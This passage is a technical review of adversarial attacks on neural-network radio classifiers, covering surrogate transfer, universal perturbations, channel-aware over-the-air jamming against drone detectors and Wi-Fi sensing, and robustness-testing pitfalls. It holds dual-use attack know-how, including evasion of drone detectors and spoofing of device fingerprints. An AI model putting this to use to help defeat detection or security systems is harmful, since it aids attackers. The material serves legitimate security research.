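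The paper describes A4 as an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier, but A1 to A4 all train their surrogates on the target's own dataset. The windows in the protocol recordings also overlap heavily, because each starts one sample after the previous one. Unless the split kept neighbouring windows together, the test signals are near-copies of training signals. The surrogate and target may then have learned the same waveforms in detail, which would make transfer look easier than it is on new signals.

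For VT-CNN2, FGSM perturbations from A1 and A2 did almost as much damage as white-box ones. The attack became clearly weaker only when the surrogate had a different number of layers or was a different type of network.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly towards the nearest decision boundary and stops as soon as the label changes. It has no fixed budget, so the power of the perturbation varies. The modulation results are for an SNR of 16 dB:

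| What the attacker lacks | Protocol: accuracy | Protocol: PSR | Modulation: accuracy | Modulation: PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 8.1% | −12.1 dB | 17.3% | −15.7 dB |
| Seed (A1) | 38.4% | −11.2 dB | 43.7% | −15.7 dB |
| Layer sizes (A2) | 61.9% | −11.4 dB | 46.6% | −13.2 dB |
| Number of layers (A3) | 58.0% | −10.2 dB | 47.2% | −8.3 dB |
| Type of network (A4) | 77.0% | −20.0 dB | 63.2% | −14.6 dB |

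The modulation columns show most clearly that the seed matters. At almost the same power, a new seed raises accuracy under attack from 17.3% to 43.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small differences between surrogate and target grow over DeepFool's iterations. A simpler explanation is that DeepFool stops just beyond the surrogate's boundary, so a target whose boundary lies slightly further out still classifies the signal correctly.

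The 77.0% figure exaggerates the effect of not knowing the network type, because the perturbation used was about 8 dB weaker than the white-box one, although the paper's text describes it as stronger than the FGSM perturbation at −12.1 dB.

Another experiment supports the boundary explanation. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, computed Carlini-Wagner perturbations on VT-CNN2 and applied them to an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the receiver averages. The networks in this ensemble all had the same architecture. Sahay and colleagues varied the margin by which the wrong class had to lead in the raw scores:

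| Required margin | Accuracy of VT-CNN2 | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 41.9% |
| 20 | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| 30 | 71.6% | 71.6% |

With no margin, most perturbations that fool VT-CNN2 fail against the ensemble. With a margin of 20 or 30, the two classifiers make errors about equally often, so nearly every perturbation that works on one probably works on the other. VT-CNN2's accuracy rises with the margin, presumably because the search more often fails to find a perturbation that has the required margin.

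### Time or frequency

Sahay and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a perturbation remains effective when the receiver represents the signal differently. They trained four architectures on I/Q samples and again on the discrete Fourier transform of those samples, which gives the strength and phase of each frequency. Both versions contain the same information, and any perturbation of one has an exact equivalent in the other.

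When the attacker knew the representation but not the architecture, the target network was always more accurate than the network used to compute the perturbation. On RML2016.10a, a network combining convolutional and recurrent layers (a CRNN) lost almost no accuracy when the perturbation was weaker than the noise and had been computed on one of the other three architectures.

When the attacker knew the architecture but not the representation, the results varied widely. These are accuracies under one-step gradient attacks at an SNR of 18 dB:

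| Dataset and network | PNR | Attack computed on | Accuracy of that network | Accuracy with the other representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a, convolutional | 5 dB | I/Q samples | 39.1% | 89.5% |
| RML2016.10a, CRNN | 5 dB | Frequencies | 31.0% | 94.3% |
| RML2018.01A, convolutional | 10 dB | I/Q samples | 43.8% | 87.2% |
| RML2018.01A, CRNN | 10 dB | I/Q samples | 25.9% | 40.4% |

The last row shows that a secret representation doesn't always help much.

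These comparisons change the network's weights as well as its input representation. The ensembles help to separate the two effects. Under an iterative attack at a PNR of 8 dB, VT-CNN2 had an accuracy of 22.2%, and the single-architecture ensemble had 25.9%. New weights alone therefore made little difference. An ensemble mixing two architectures and both representations reached 90.5%. Part of that gain comes from training with added noise, since a single network trained that way reached 47.9%.

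Sahay and colleagues used only four modulations from each dataset, chosen because classifiers recognise them equally well from I/Q samples and from frequencies. This left out QAM16, QAM64 and WBFM, which are among the easiest in RML2016.10a to attack, so perturbations might transfer better on the full dataset.

### One perturbation for every signal

A surrogate doesn't help an attacker who lacks the exact input, because a tailored perturbation depends on both. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore built a universal perturbation, which the attacker can compute before any signal arrives:

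1. Take N example signals with their labels. For each one, compute the gradient of the loss for the true class and scale it to a length of one, which gives n₁, …, n_N.
2. Stack these as the rows of a table and find its first principal component, the unit vector v that makes the sum of (nᵢ · v)² as large as possible.
3. Multiply v by the largest permitted norm.

Suppose three scaled gradients in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The sum of their squared dot products with v is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28 for v = (1, 0) and 0.72 for v = (0, 1), so the first principal component is (1, 0). In the straight-line approximation, a step in this direction raises the loss of the three signals by 100%, 80% and 80% as much as a step tailored to each signal. Real gradients are much less aligned than these. The method also doesn't determine the sign of v, since v and −v give the same sum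 but push the signal in opposite directions, and Sadeghi and Larsson don't explain how they chose it.

They needed only 0.3 seconds to compute a universal perturbation from 50 signals, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method. At a PSR of −10 dB, it halved VT-CNN2's accuracy, a much larger drop than Gaussian noise of the same power caused. But at the same PSR and an SNR of 10 dB, their attack tailored to each input left no signal correctly classified. If they tested the universal perturbation at that SNR too, an attacker who had the weights but not the input left about half of the classifier's original accuracy intact.

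Sadeghi and Larsson then assumed that the attacker also didn't know the model's weights or the signal's timing. They computed a universal perturbation on a fully connected network and shifted it by a random number of samples, wrapping the end around to the beginning. It lowered VT-CNN2's accuracy almost as much as the unshifted white-box perturbation did. The perturbation still works when shifted, a property they call shift invariance, probably because the recordings start at arbitrary points in a transmission and the classifier has to recognise patterns wherever they occur.

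Tailored perturbations are much more sensitive to timing. Zhang and colleagues found that a shift of one sample weakened FGSM considerably. On RML2016.10a, the attack's effect levelled off at a shift of about ten samples, and by then the weakest perturbation they tested did no more damage than noise. On the protocol data, the effect levelled off at about 100 samples, and the attack still did more damage than noise. Using a perturbation computed for a different recording also weakened the attack.

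Zhang and colleagues state that shift invariance fails when the shift is only part of a window. This contradicts Sadeghi and Larsson, who used random shifts of that kind. Zhang and colleagues tested only tailored attacks, so their experiments don't resolve the disagreement.

A receiver can learn a fixed perturbation and remove it. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* describes a receiver that averages the disturbance over 10,000 known pilot signals and subtracts the result. This restored VT-CNN2's accuracy to 67%, compared with 69% without an attack. The paper's attack instead trains a generator network to turn random numbers into many different universal perturbations. Against an undefended modulation classifier, these were not significantly more effective than a single universal perturbation, but subtraction worked much less well against them. The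 attack was only slightly weaker when the attacker had to train the generator on a fully connected surrogate.

### Nine networks for cognitive radar

A cognitive radar analyses the signals around it and adapts to them. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the target is a network that recognises which of ten kinds of jamming a radar is receiving. The jammer perturbs its own signal, so it has the original waveform. Xing and colleagues trained nine convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks (transformers relate each part of a signal to every other part) on simulated signals, then tested how well attacks transferred between all 72 ordered pairs.

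The momentum iterative method fooled the surrogate, the network it was computed on, 93% of the time, but other networks only 44% of the time. Its success rate was lowest, at 20%, when it attacked transformers with perturbations computed on convolutional networks. The team's method averages gradients computed on randomly cut, shifted and distorted copies of the signal, so that the perturbation depends less on details of the surrogate. It fooled the surrogate 85% of the time and other networks 67% of the time. Its success rate from convolutional networks to transformers was 53%.

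Knowing the model therefore appears to help the momentum method by 49 points and the new method by 18. But an attacker would choose the momentum method only if they had the weights, and would otherwise choose the new one. The fairest comparison is therefore between 93% for the momentum method with the weights and 67% for the new method without them, a difference of 26 points.

Xing and colleagues also measured cos φ between surrogate and target gradients during the attacks. The gradients were better aligned under another method than under theirs for most of the later steps, but that method's attacks transferred less well. With a convolutional surrogate, for example, they fooled one transformer 42% of the time, versus 59% for Xing and colleagues' method. The gradient measurements used only 32 signals, but the result suggests that the angle between gradients is not enough to predict transfer.

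### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies find that an attacker loses almost nothing without the model, while others find a large loss:

| Source and attack | PSR | Surrogate's training data | Loss without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson, universal | −20 to −10 dB | Not stated | Very small |
| *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, universal | −20 to −10 dB | Same distribution as the target's | Small |
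| Zhang and colleagues, FGSM on protocols | −24 to −10 dB | The target's own | 1 to 7 points for the seed, 22 to 36 for the network type |
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepFool | −20 to −8 dB | The target's own | 26 to 30 points for the seed, 46 to 69 for the network type |
| Sahay and colleagues, one-step and iterative | −28 to −8 dB | Apparently the target's own | From almost nothing to more than 70 points |
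| Xing and colleagues, iterative | Not given as a power ratio | Apparently the target's own | 18 to 49 points, depending on the attack |

The type of attack explains most of the disagreement. Both studies that find a small loss compare one universal attack with another, so even their white-box attacker does not use knowledge of the input. A direction that harms many different signals probably reflects something that most networks learn from the data, so it depends less on any one network's weights. The same black-box results would show a large loss if they were compared with a white-box attack tailored to each input.

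Tailored attacks that use the whole budget transfer better than those that stop at the surrogate's boundary. The protocol results show that the size of the budget also matters. However, the two universal studies used budgets in a similar range to the others, so budget alone cannot explain why their losses were so small.

Training data can't explain much of the disagreement either, because nearly all the surrogates were trained on the target's own data or something very close to it. This makes all the transfer results optimistic for the attacker. An attacker who had to collect and label signals with different equipment in a different place would probably do worse, but none of these experiments measures how much worse.

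### What secrecy is worth

Keeping only the weights secret gives weak protection. An attacker is in the position of A1 if they hold a leaked model that the operator has since retrained with a new seed. Retraining would have restored at most 7 points of the protocol classifier's accuracy against FGSM and about 30 points against DeepFool, but an attacker who knew about the retraining could use FGSM.

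An attacker who doesn't know the architecture needs more power. With access to the weights, an attacker using FGSM can reduce the recurrent protocol classifier's accuracy to 44% at a PSR of −18 dB. An attacker who doesn't know the type of network needs about −10 dB, roughly six times the power, to reduce it to 42%. In the straight-line approximation, that corresponds to a cos φ of about 0.4. The extra power can make the attack detectable, since Zhang and colleagues cite a detection method that works once the interference reaches about −10 dB.

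Keeping the signal representation secret protected some of Sahay and colleagues' networks very well. But there are only a few obvious representations, so an attacker could train surrogates on both I/Q samples and frequencies and look for a perturbation that works on all of them. They didn't test this attack.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's surrogate also can't predict how much protection secrecy will give. For Xing and colleagues' method, success rates ranged from just over 20% for the worst pair of networks to at least 96% for the best. An attacker who gets no feedback from the target can't tell where in this range the attack falls either.

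## How much of the attack survives transmission over the air?

If the attacker has direct access to the classifier's input, the perturbation reaches the classifier exactly as computed. Over the air, the channel and the receiver weaken it, rotate its phase, shift it in time and add noise. How much damage remains depends mainly on where the attacker is and what they know about the channel.

### Three positions for the attacker

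Flowers, Buehrer and Headley sort attacks by where the perturbation enters, in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*.

An attacker with direct access adds the perturbation inside the eavesdropper's signal processing, after the channel and the receiver have acted on the signal. The attacker therefore knows their effect, and nothing distorts the perturbation. The perturbation also never reaches the intended receiver. Flowers and colleagues consider this attack useful for finding the worst case but less realistic for radio, because someone must already have compromised the eavesdropper's receiver.

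In a self-protect attack, the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper. The signal and perturbation leave the antenna together and stay aligned. But the transmitter cannot predict the eavesdropper's noise or its tuning and timing errors, and the friendly receiver has to decode the message with the perturbation in it.

In a cover attack, a separate emitter sends the perturbation, which combines with the signal only at the eavesdropper's receiver. One well-powered emitter could hide several small transmitters that have no power to spare. A jammer attacking someone else's link also sends its perturbation separately, so it too combines with the signal only at the receiver.

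| Position | What a white-box attacker must know besides the model | What the attacker controls | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The exact samples at the classifier's input | Those samples | Nothing, once inside the receiver |
| Self-protect | The transmitted signal | That signal, with the perturbation aligned to it | The channel, noise, the receiver's errors, and the need to keep the message readable |
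| Cover | The signal and the channel to the receiver, or a perturbation that works without them | Only a second signal | All of the above except the shared antenna, plus a separate channel and unknown timing |

Flowers and colleagues tested direct access and self-protect attacks, both with the classifier's weights, and left cover attacks to later work.

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes is suited only to an attacker who can alter the classifier's input directly. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which leaves the signal just past the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker who transmits over the air has to move the signal further past the boundary, which takes more power.

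### Why the weights are not enough

Flowers and colleagues separate working out what the classifier should see from making it see that. The weights help only with the first. In the channel model by Kim and colleagues, the classifier receives

Hₜs + Hₐδ + n

where Hₜ and Hₐ, the channels from the transmitter and the attacker, change the strength and phase of the signal s and the perturbation δ, and n is noise. The gradient tells the attacker what Hₐδ should be, but the attacker can choose only δ.

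Suppose a toy classifier reads two I/Q samples, adds their in-phase parts, subtracts 1, and chooses class A if the result is positive and class B if it is negative. Both samples arrive as (1, 0), which gives a score of 1. An attacker with the weights sees that lowering the in-phase parts reduces the score fastest, and transmits (−0.6, 0) on top of each sample. The result depends on how far the attacker's channel rotates the phase:

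| Rotation | Perturbation on arrival | Each received sample | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (−0.6, 0) | (0.4, 0) | −0.2 | B |
| 90° | (0, −0.6) | (1, −0.6) | 1.0 | A |
| 180° | (0.6, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 2.2 | A |

The channel can rotate the perturbation without changing its power. A 90-degree rotation removes its effect, and a 180-degree rotation makes the classifier more confident of the right answer. For a rotation φ the score is 1 − 1.2 cos φ, and the attack works only if the score is negative, which requires φ to be within about 34 degrees of zero. If all rotations are equally likely, the attack succeeds 19% of the time. An attacker who knows that the channel rotates by 90 degrees can transmit (0, 0.6) instead, so that it arrives as (−0.6, 0).

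The channel can also weaken the perturbation. If it halves the amplitude without rotating the perturbation, the score falls only to 0.4 and the label stays at A.

Hardware also limits the attack. Flowers and colleagues mention that receivers filter out frequencies outside the band of interest, power amplifiers distort waveforms, and a receiver's converter rounds each sample to a fixed set of levels. A directional antenna can help the attacker, for instance by aiming a jammer's energy at the eavesdropper and away from the friendly receiver.

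### Designing the perturbation for the channel

Kim and colleagues simulated a separate emitter attacking VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. Their attacker is perfectly synchronised with the signal. They plot accuracy without giving values in the text, so their experiments are more useful for ranking attacks than for measuring how much each one lowers accuracy.

Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, which ignores the attacker's channel, had almost no effect at low PNRs once it passed through the simulated one. Kim and colleagues tried three ways to repair it:

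- Channel inversion divides each sample of the perturbation by the channel's effect on it, so that the intended shape arrives.
- A least-squares version brings the received perturbation as close as possible to the intended one, or a scaled copy of it, within the power limit.
- The "maximum received perturbation power" attack multiplies each sample by the complex conjugate of the channel's effect. This cancels the phase rotation and puts more power where the channel is strong.

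Channel inversion did much worse than the maximum-power attack because it puts more of its power into the samples that the channel weakens most. Suppose the channel passes one sample at full strength and the next at a tenth, the attacker wants to change both equally, and the perturbation's norm may be at most 1. Inversion transmits about (0.1, 1.0), which arrives as (0.1, 0.1). The maximum-power attack transmits about (1.0, 0.1), which arrives as (1.0, 0.01). If the score is the sum of the two samples, inversion moves it by about 0.2 and the maximum-power attack by about 1.0.

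The maximum-power attack is the fast gradient method with the channel included. In the linear approximation, a perturbation δ raises the loss by the product of Hₐδ and the gradient g. For a fixed transmitted power, that product is largest when δ points along Hₐ*g, where the star denotes the complex conjugate.

The untargeted version of this attack performed best across most PNRs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to it being freer to choose a direction, since a targeted attack on 11 modulations has only 10 wrong classes to aim for.

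They then tested attackers with less knowledge. An attacker who knows only the channel's distribution can draw many random channels from it, compute a perturbation for each, and transmit the perturbations' first principal component. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation uses the same method, but with signals instead of channels. The distribution-only attack was weaker than a universal attack that used the exact channel but only 40 example signals in place of the exact input. At high PNRs, that universal attack even beat channel inversion, which uses both the exact channel and the exact input. Knowing the channel therefore helped this simulated attacker more than knowing the signal.

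A universal perturbation computed on a surrogate with the target's architecture did about as well as the attack whose only information about the channel was its distribution. When the surrogate had one extra hidden layer, the perturbation did no better at high perturbation-to-noise ratios than the attack that did not account for the channel.

How much an attacker gains from knowing a channel's distribution depends heavily on phase. In the toy example, an attacker who knows only that all rotations are equally likely gains nothing, because the attack succeeds 19% of the time whatever phase they choose. Kim and colleagues specify a distribution for the strength of the fading but not for its phase. If their simulated channels favoured some rotations, the attack with limited information would appear more effective than it would on a channel where all rotations are equally likely.

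The PNR values are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues limit the attacker's transmit power, and in their channel formula distance alone reduces the perturbation's amplitude to 0.2%, a loss of 54 dB. A perturbation transmitted at the power of the noise would then arrive far too weak to matter. They may have rescaled the channel or measured the PNR at the receiver, but their description doesn't make this clear.

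Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both with a single transmission, they had to design the perturbation for the two channels jointly. An operator can therefore make the attacker's task harder by comparing classifiers in different places, although an attacker who knows every channel can still attempt a joint design.

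### Noise, timing and tuning

A self-protect attacker avoids the separate channel, but the eavesdropper's receiver still affects the attack. Flowers and colleagues simulated three of the receiver's effects, using FGSM perturbations computed with the target's weights.

Noise sometimes restored the correct label. In one test, random noise was added 1,000 times at each noise level to a BPSK signal that the classifier got wrong at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB. Once the noise had about half the power of the perturbation, the correct class scored highest on average. A QPSK signal became more sensitive to noise but stayed misclassified, and the 8PSK and QAM16 signals showed no such effect.

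In larger tests by Flowers and colleagues, an eavesdropper with very little noise misclassified nearly every BPSK signal at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 8 dB, but one with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB still classified 20% correctly. A noisier receiver can therefore be harder to fool. Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they fixed the perturbation-to-noise ratio, with accuracy under attack falling as the SNR fell. The results are compatible because the perturbation in Kim's tests grew with the noise, whereas Flowers and colleagues kept it fixed relative to the signal.

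Timing misalignment had a larger effect. An eavesdropper cuts the incoming signal into windows of 128 samples, which rarely start where the attacker assumed. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 12 dB, a shift of four samples raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by 20%, presumably meaning percentage points. Four samples are half a symbol in this dataset, and shifts beyond a full symbol weakened the attack little further, much as in Zhang and colleagues' misalignment tests. Universal perturbations can tolerate such shifts, but the attack is weaker.

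The third effect is an error in the eavesdropper's estimate of the carrier frequency. An offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate, the smallest that Flowers and colleagues tested, raised accuracy under attack by about 10%. This offset rotates the phase by 0.36 degrees per sample, or 46 degrees over 128 samples. The signal and the perturbation rotate together, so they stay aligned, but the classifier no longer receives the input for which the attacker computed the gradient. The classifier worked well on ordinary signals with such offsets because its training data included offsets of up to 1%.

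Flowers and colleagues tested timing and frequency errors separately. A real eavesdropper would make both at once, and the combined loss in attack effectiveness may not equal the sum of the separate losses. Their attacker also did not allow for these errors. An attacker who averaged gradients over many time shifts and frequency offsets, as white-box attackers do over randomized defences, would probably lose less effectiveness.

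### The cost to the transmitter

A self-protect attacker still wants the message to get through, so Flowers and colleagues also measured bit errors at the friendly receiver. They expressed the degradation as the increase in SNR, and therefore in transmitted power, needed to return the bit error rate to its level without an attack.

| Modulation | Signal-to-perturbation ratio | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Cost to the link |
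|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 8 dB | Near 0% at high SNR, 20% at 10 dB | About 2 dB more power |
| BPSK | 4 dB | About 0% | About 4 dB more power |
| QAM16 | 4 dB | At the same bit error rate, higher than without an attack | About 16% of bits wrong, even without noise |
| QAM16 | 0 dB | At the same bit error rate, higher than without an attack | About 25% of bits wrong, even without noise |

Hiding the modulation carries a fairly small penalty for BPSK. An increase of 2 dB is 58% more power, and an increase of 4 dB is two and a half times the power. At SNRs above 15 dB, even the stronger perturbation had no noticeable effect on the bit error rate. QPSK needed 4 dB more power to bring the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20%.

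There is no comparable power figure for QAM16, and more power would not solve the problem. The errors occur even without noise, and if the transmitter raises its power while keeping the ratio of perturbation to signal fixed, the perturbation grows with the signal. At a bit error rate of 25%, an average of one of the four bits in each QAM16 symbol is wrong. Flowers and colleagues conclude that attacks this strong would often hurt the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. Weaker attacks fooled the eavesdropper at high SNR but lost their effect as the noise grew.

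The geometry of the two modulations explains much of the difference. A synchronised BPSK receiver reads only the in-phase part of each symbol, so it ignores the half of FGSM's power in the quadrature part. QAM16 carries data in both parts, and its states are closer together. 8PSK falls in between. At ratios of 8 dB or less, 8PSK had bit errors even without noise, so bringing the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% would usually require error-correcting codes, which use up part of the link's capacity.

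These results are for FGSM, which ignores the message. Flowers and colleagues expect that an attack also designed to limit bit errors could do better.

### Fading in simulation and on a testbed

In *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) designed a white-box jamming signal for many inputs at once, without assuming that it lines up exactly with the target's transmission. Their gradient formula includes the attacker's channel, as Kim and colleagues' does. They tested the signal on a classifier that identified the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A with 60% accuracy when not under attack.

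Without fading, the jamming signal cut accuracy from about 60% to about 20%. With simulated fading at high SNR, it cut accuracy from about 60% to about 30%, so the attack kept about three quarters of its effect. This loss is much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues found for attacks that ignore the channel, probably because this attack accounts for the channel and does not depend on one exact input.

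Restuccia and colleagues also attacked a network that identifies 500 Wi-Fi devices. In some cases at high SNR, the attack reduced accuracy from 70% to 20% on the ten devices the network recognised best. Because they worked with stored recordings, they did not measure bit errors, so it is unclear whether the intended receiver could still have decoded the jammed signals.

An expanded paper with the same title, by Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022), adds an experiment with real radios. A network learned to recognise five transmitters from their hardware fingerprints with 59% accuracy. The experiment then used five other radios to impersonate them. When the impersonating radios sent their own signals, the network attributed 20% of them to the intended device, the rate expected from random guessing. When they replayed recordings of the real devices, the rate rose only to 30%.

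Restuccia and colleagues attribute the replay's poor result to the channel. The channel is part of the explanation, since a replayed signal passes through one channel to the recorder and another to the target. But the replaying radio also adds its own hardware fingerprint, which is what the network learned to detect, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

A trained attack, which adjusted its signals according to the target network's outputs, did far better, and its impersonation worked up to 97% of the time. The attacker had neither the weights nor a model of the channel, but feedback from the target made up for both. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that an attacker who cannot see the network's outputs could watch for acknowledgements from the receiver, though a passive eavesdropper sends none.

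### Drone detectors

None of the live experiments described here transmitted a perturbation computed from the target's own weights. But an attacker with the weights could have transmitted the same signals, so the best white-box attack would do at least as much damage with the same equipment, power and access to the target.

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (December 2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues tested systems that find drones by their radio signals. The detectors turn a recording into a spectrogram and look for each drone's transmissions in it, as an image-recognition system looks for objects. To hide one type of drone while leaving the others visible, the attacker sends an extra signal from a separate transmitter. This is a cover attack, with a universal perturbation that needs no synchronisation.

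The team first added the perturbation digitally, at a tenth of the drone signal's power. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the drone's signals a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They then transmitted a perturbation trained on surrogates of all five detectors and counted how many of the drone's signals each detector missed. These are the results for one model, the Mavic 2 Zoom:

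| Detector | Precision, no attack | Precision, white-box, digital | Precision, surrogates, digital | Missed at 3 m, over the air | Missed at 5 m | Missed at 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 71.5% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv11 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
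| Faster R-CNN | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 90.3% | 90.7% | 87.5% |

Without the attack, the detectors missed at most 9.6% of this drone's signals over the air. The attack also somewhat affected detection of the other drones. The largest change was for YOLOv11 at 5 metres, which missed 3.9% of their signals without the attack and 16.0% with it.

The attack may look stronger over the air than on stored data because the two tests used different measures, so their results are not comparable. The stored-data test used average precision, which takes every confidence level into account. The live test counted a signal as missed if the detector's confidence was below 0.4, so a perturbation that lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as a complete success in that test while leaving some average precision intact.

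This is strong evidence that a perturbation designed on a computer can survive a real channel without synchronisation, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The drones were idling in an office at fixed distances, and the target kept to one radio channel. Gazit and colleagues also adjusted the transmitter's power so that the perturbation arrived at the same level as in the digital tests. An attacker who didn't know the distance to the detector would have to guess the right power.

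Gazit and colleagues do not report a live test with ordinary noise of the same power. Such noise had almost no effect in the digital tests, so power alone probably does not explain the live results, but a direct comparison would have settled the question. They tested four drone types but report live results for hiding only one, and say that the others showed consistent patterns. In the digital tests, however, the surrogate attack on the Mavic Pro left average precision at 0.90 or higher on two of the five detectors.

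### Wi-Fi activity recognition

In September 2026, Kim (a different Kim), Panchagatti and colleagues tested an attack from the transmitter's position in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*. They wanted to stop a device from recognising people's activities without their consent. "Zero-knowledge" here means that the attacker knows nothing about the target's model or the stretch of signal it reads.

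Wi-Fi packets include a known training signal, which the receiving device uses to measure the channel. Activity recognition relies on changes in that measurement. In this attack, the router slightly alters the training signal, so the device measures the wrong channel. If x is the normal training signal, b the alteration and h the true channel, the device measures

h(x + b) / x = h(1 + b/x)

The channel h multiplies the training signal x and the alteration b alike, so the relative error b/x arrives unchanged apart from noise. The phase rotation that ruins a separate emitter's perturbation does not affect it. The router can also measure h from the packets the device sends back, because the channel is the same in both directions. It could not do this if the device only listened.

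This measurement is valid only until the channel changes. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues put that time at about 20 milliseconds for 5 GHz Wi-Fi with people walking around. A modulation classifier's 128-microsecond recording is less than 1% as long, so a channel changing at this rate would stay almost constant throughout the recording. The earlier simulation of channel-aware attacks on VT-CNN2 instead gave each sample its own fading coefficient, which makes the channel much harder to guess than if all samples shared a single rotation.

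On stored channel measurements, the attack needed at most 1.9 dB more than attacks with direct access to the input to reach success rates of 50% and 80%. Those direct attacks also used a surrogate model, so the comparison isolates the effect of losing direct access fairly well. It does not show how the attack would compare with a white-box attack that has direct access.

The live test used two software-controlled radios with two antennas each and a classifier for five activities. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues measure the attack's success as the share of the classifier's original accuracy that it removes. At a PSR of −4 dB, the attack removed more than half of that accuracy while 99.7% of packets still arrived correctly. At −3 dB, 96.3% of packets arrived correctly, and at −2 dB the classifier did no better than random guessing. Results on the radios followed the same trend as those on stored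 data.

These perturbations are clearly perceptible. The team defines PSR as a ratio of amplitudes, so its values do not match the power ratios used for modulation classifiers. Depending on how the team converted PSR to decibels, −4 dB corresponds to roughly 16% or 40% of the training signal's power. The data part of each packet is not perturbed, which helps explain why communication still works.

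A bit error rate can be a misleading measure of harm. At −4 dB, about 3 in 10,000 bits were wrong, but the errors were concentrated in a few packets for which the device had measured the channel badly, and nearly all the other packets were free of errors. If the same errors had been spread evenly over packets of 8,000 bits, only about 9% of packets would have arrived intact.

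## When does surviving a white-box test show that a classifier is robust?

A successful attack proves that a damaging perturbation exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it. The search may have stopped too early, taken steps of the wrong size or followed a misleading gradient. The researchers may also have attacked the classifier without its defence, which gives little evidence of how the two work together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

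### Attacks that include the defence

An adaptive attack is one that researchers design after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it and constrained only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues think tests without an adaptive attack are of very limited use. Existing attacks and their default settings come from work on earlier models, so they may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness.

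Suppose the defence is a denoiser D that cleans the signal before it reaches the classifier f. The defended system computes f(D(x)), so an adaptive attack raises the loss

L( f(D(x + r)), y )

An attack that ignores the denoiser raises L(f(x + r), y) instead, and the researchers then pass the finished perturbation through D. In effect, they use the undefended classifier as a surrogate for the defended system and measure how well the attack transfers.

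Whether an attack accounts for the defense can decide the result. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined an image denoiser whose designers had tested it only against attackers unaware of it. They ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, with a smaller perturbation budget than the designers had considered, and accuracy fell to 0%.

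### Gradient masking

Including the defence does not help if its gradients are useless. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead attacks even though damaging perturbations still exist.

The toy classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and chooses class A if the score is positive. If the defender first rounds each input to the nearest tenth, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack never changes the input. But the earlier perturbation, which lowers x₁ from 1 to 0.4 and raises x₂ from 0.5 to 1.1, still works. Rounding doesn't change these new values, so the score still falls from 1.5 to −0.3.

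An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by applying it when computing the score and ignoring it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −1), the same as without the defence. This is the simplest form of a method that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced for defences with steps that have no useful gradient. The paper also covers defences that repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or grows extremely large.

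"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) tested nine image defences. It circumvented seven, all of which relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely. PixelDefend, one of the six, moved each image towards the nearest likely clean image before classifying it. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy under attack, but an adaptive attack with the same perturbation budget reduced this to 9%. The two defences that held up both trained the classifier on perturbed images.

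### Warning signs

Several patterns in published results suggest that an attack was weaker than it should have been:

- **A black-box attack does more damage than the white-box one.** This is the hardness inversion described earlier.
- **A stronger attack does less damage.** Many small steps should work at least as well as one large step, and a bigger budget at least as well as a smaller one.
- **Unlimited perturbations do not bring accuracy to zero.** Without a limit, an attacker can replace the signal with one from another class.
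- **Random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed.**
- **Doubling the number of iterations causes more errors.** The attack had not finished when the researchers stopped it.

One of the broken image defences showed the first sign in its designers' own results, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations computed on another model. A better white-box attack later reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that training on perturbed images achieved without the extra defence.

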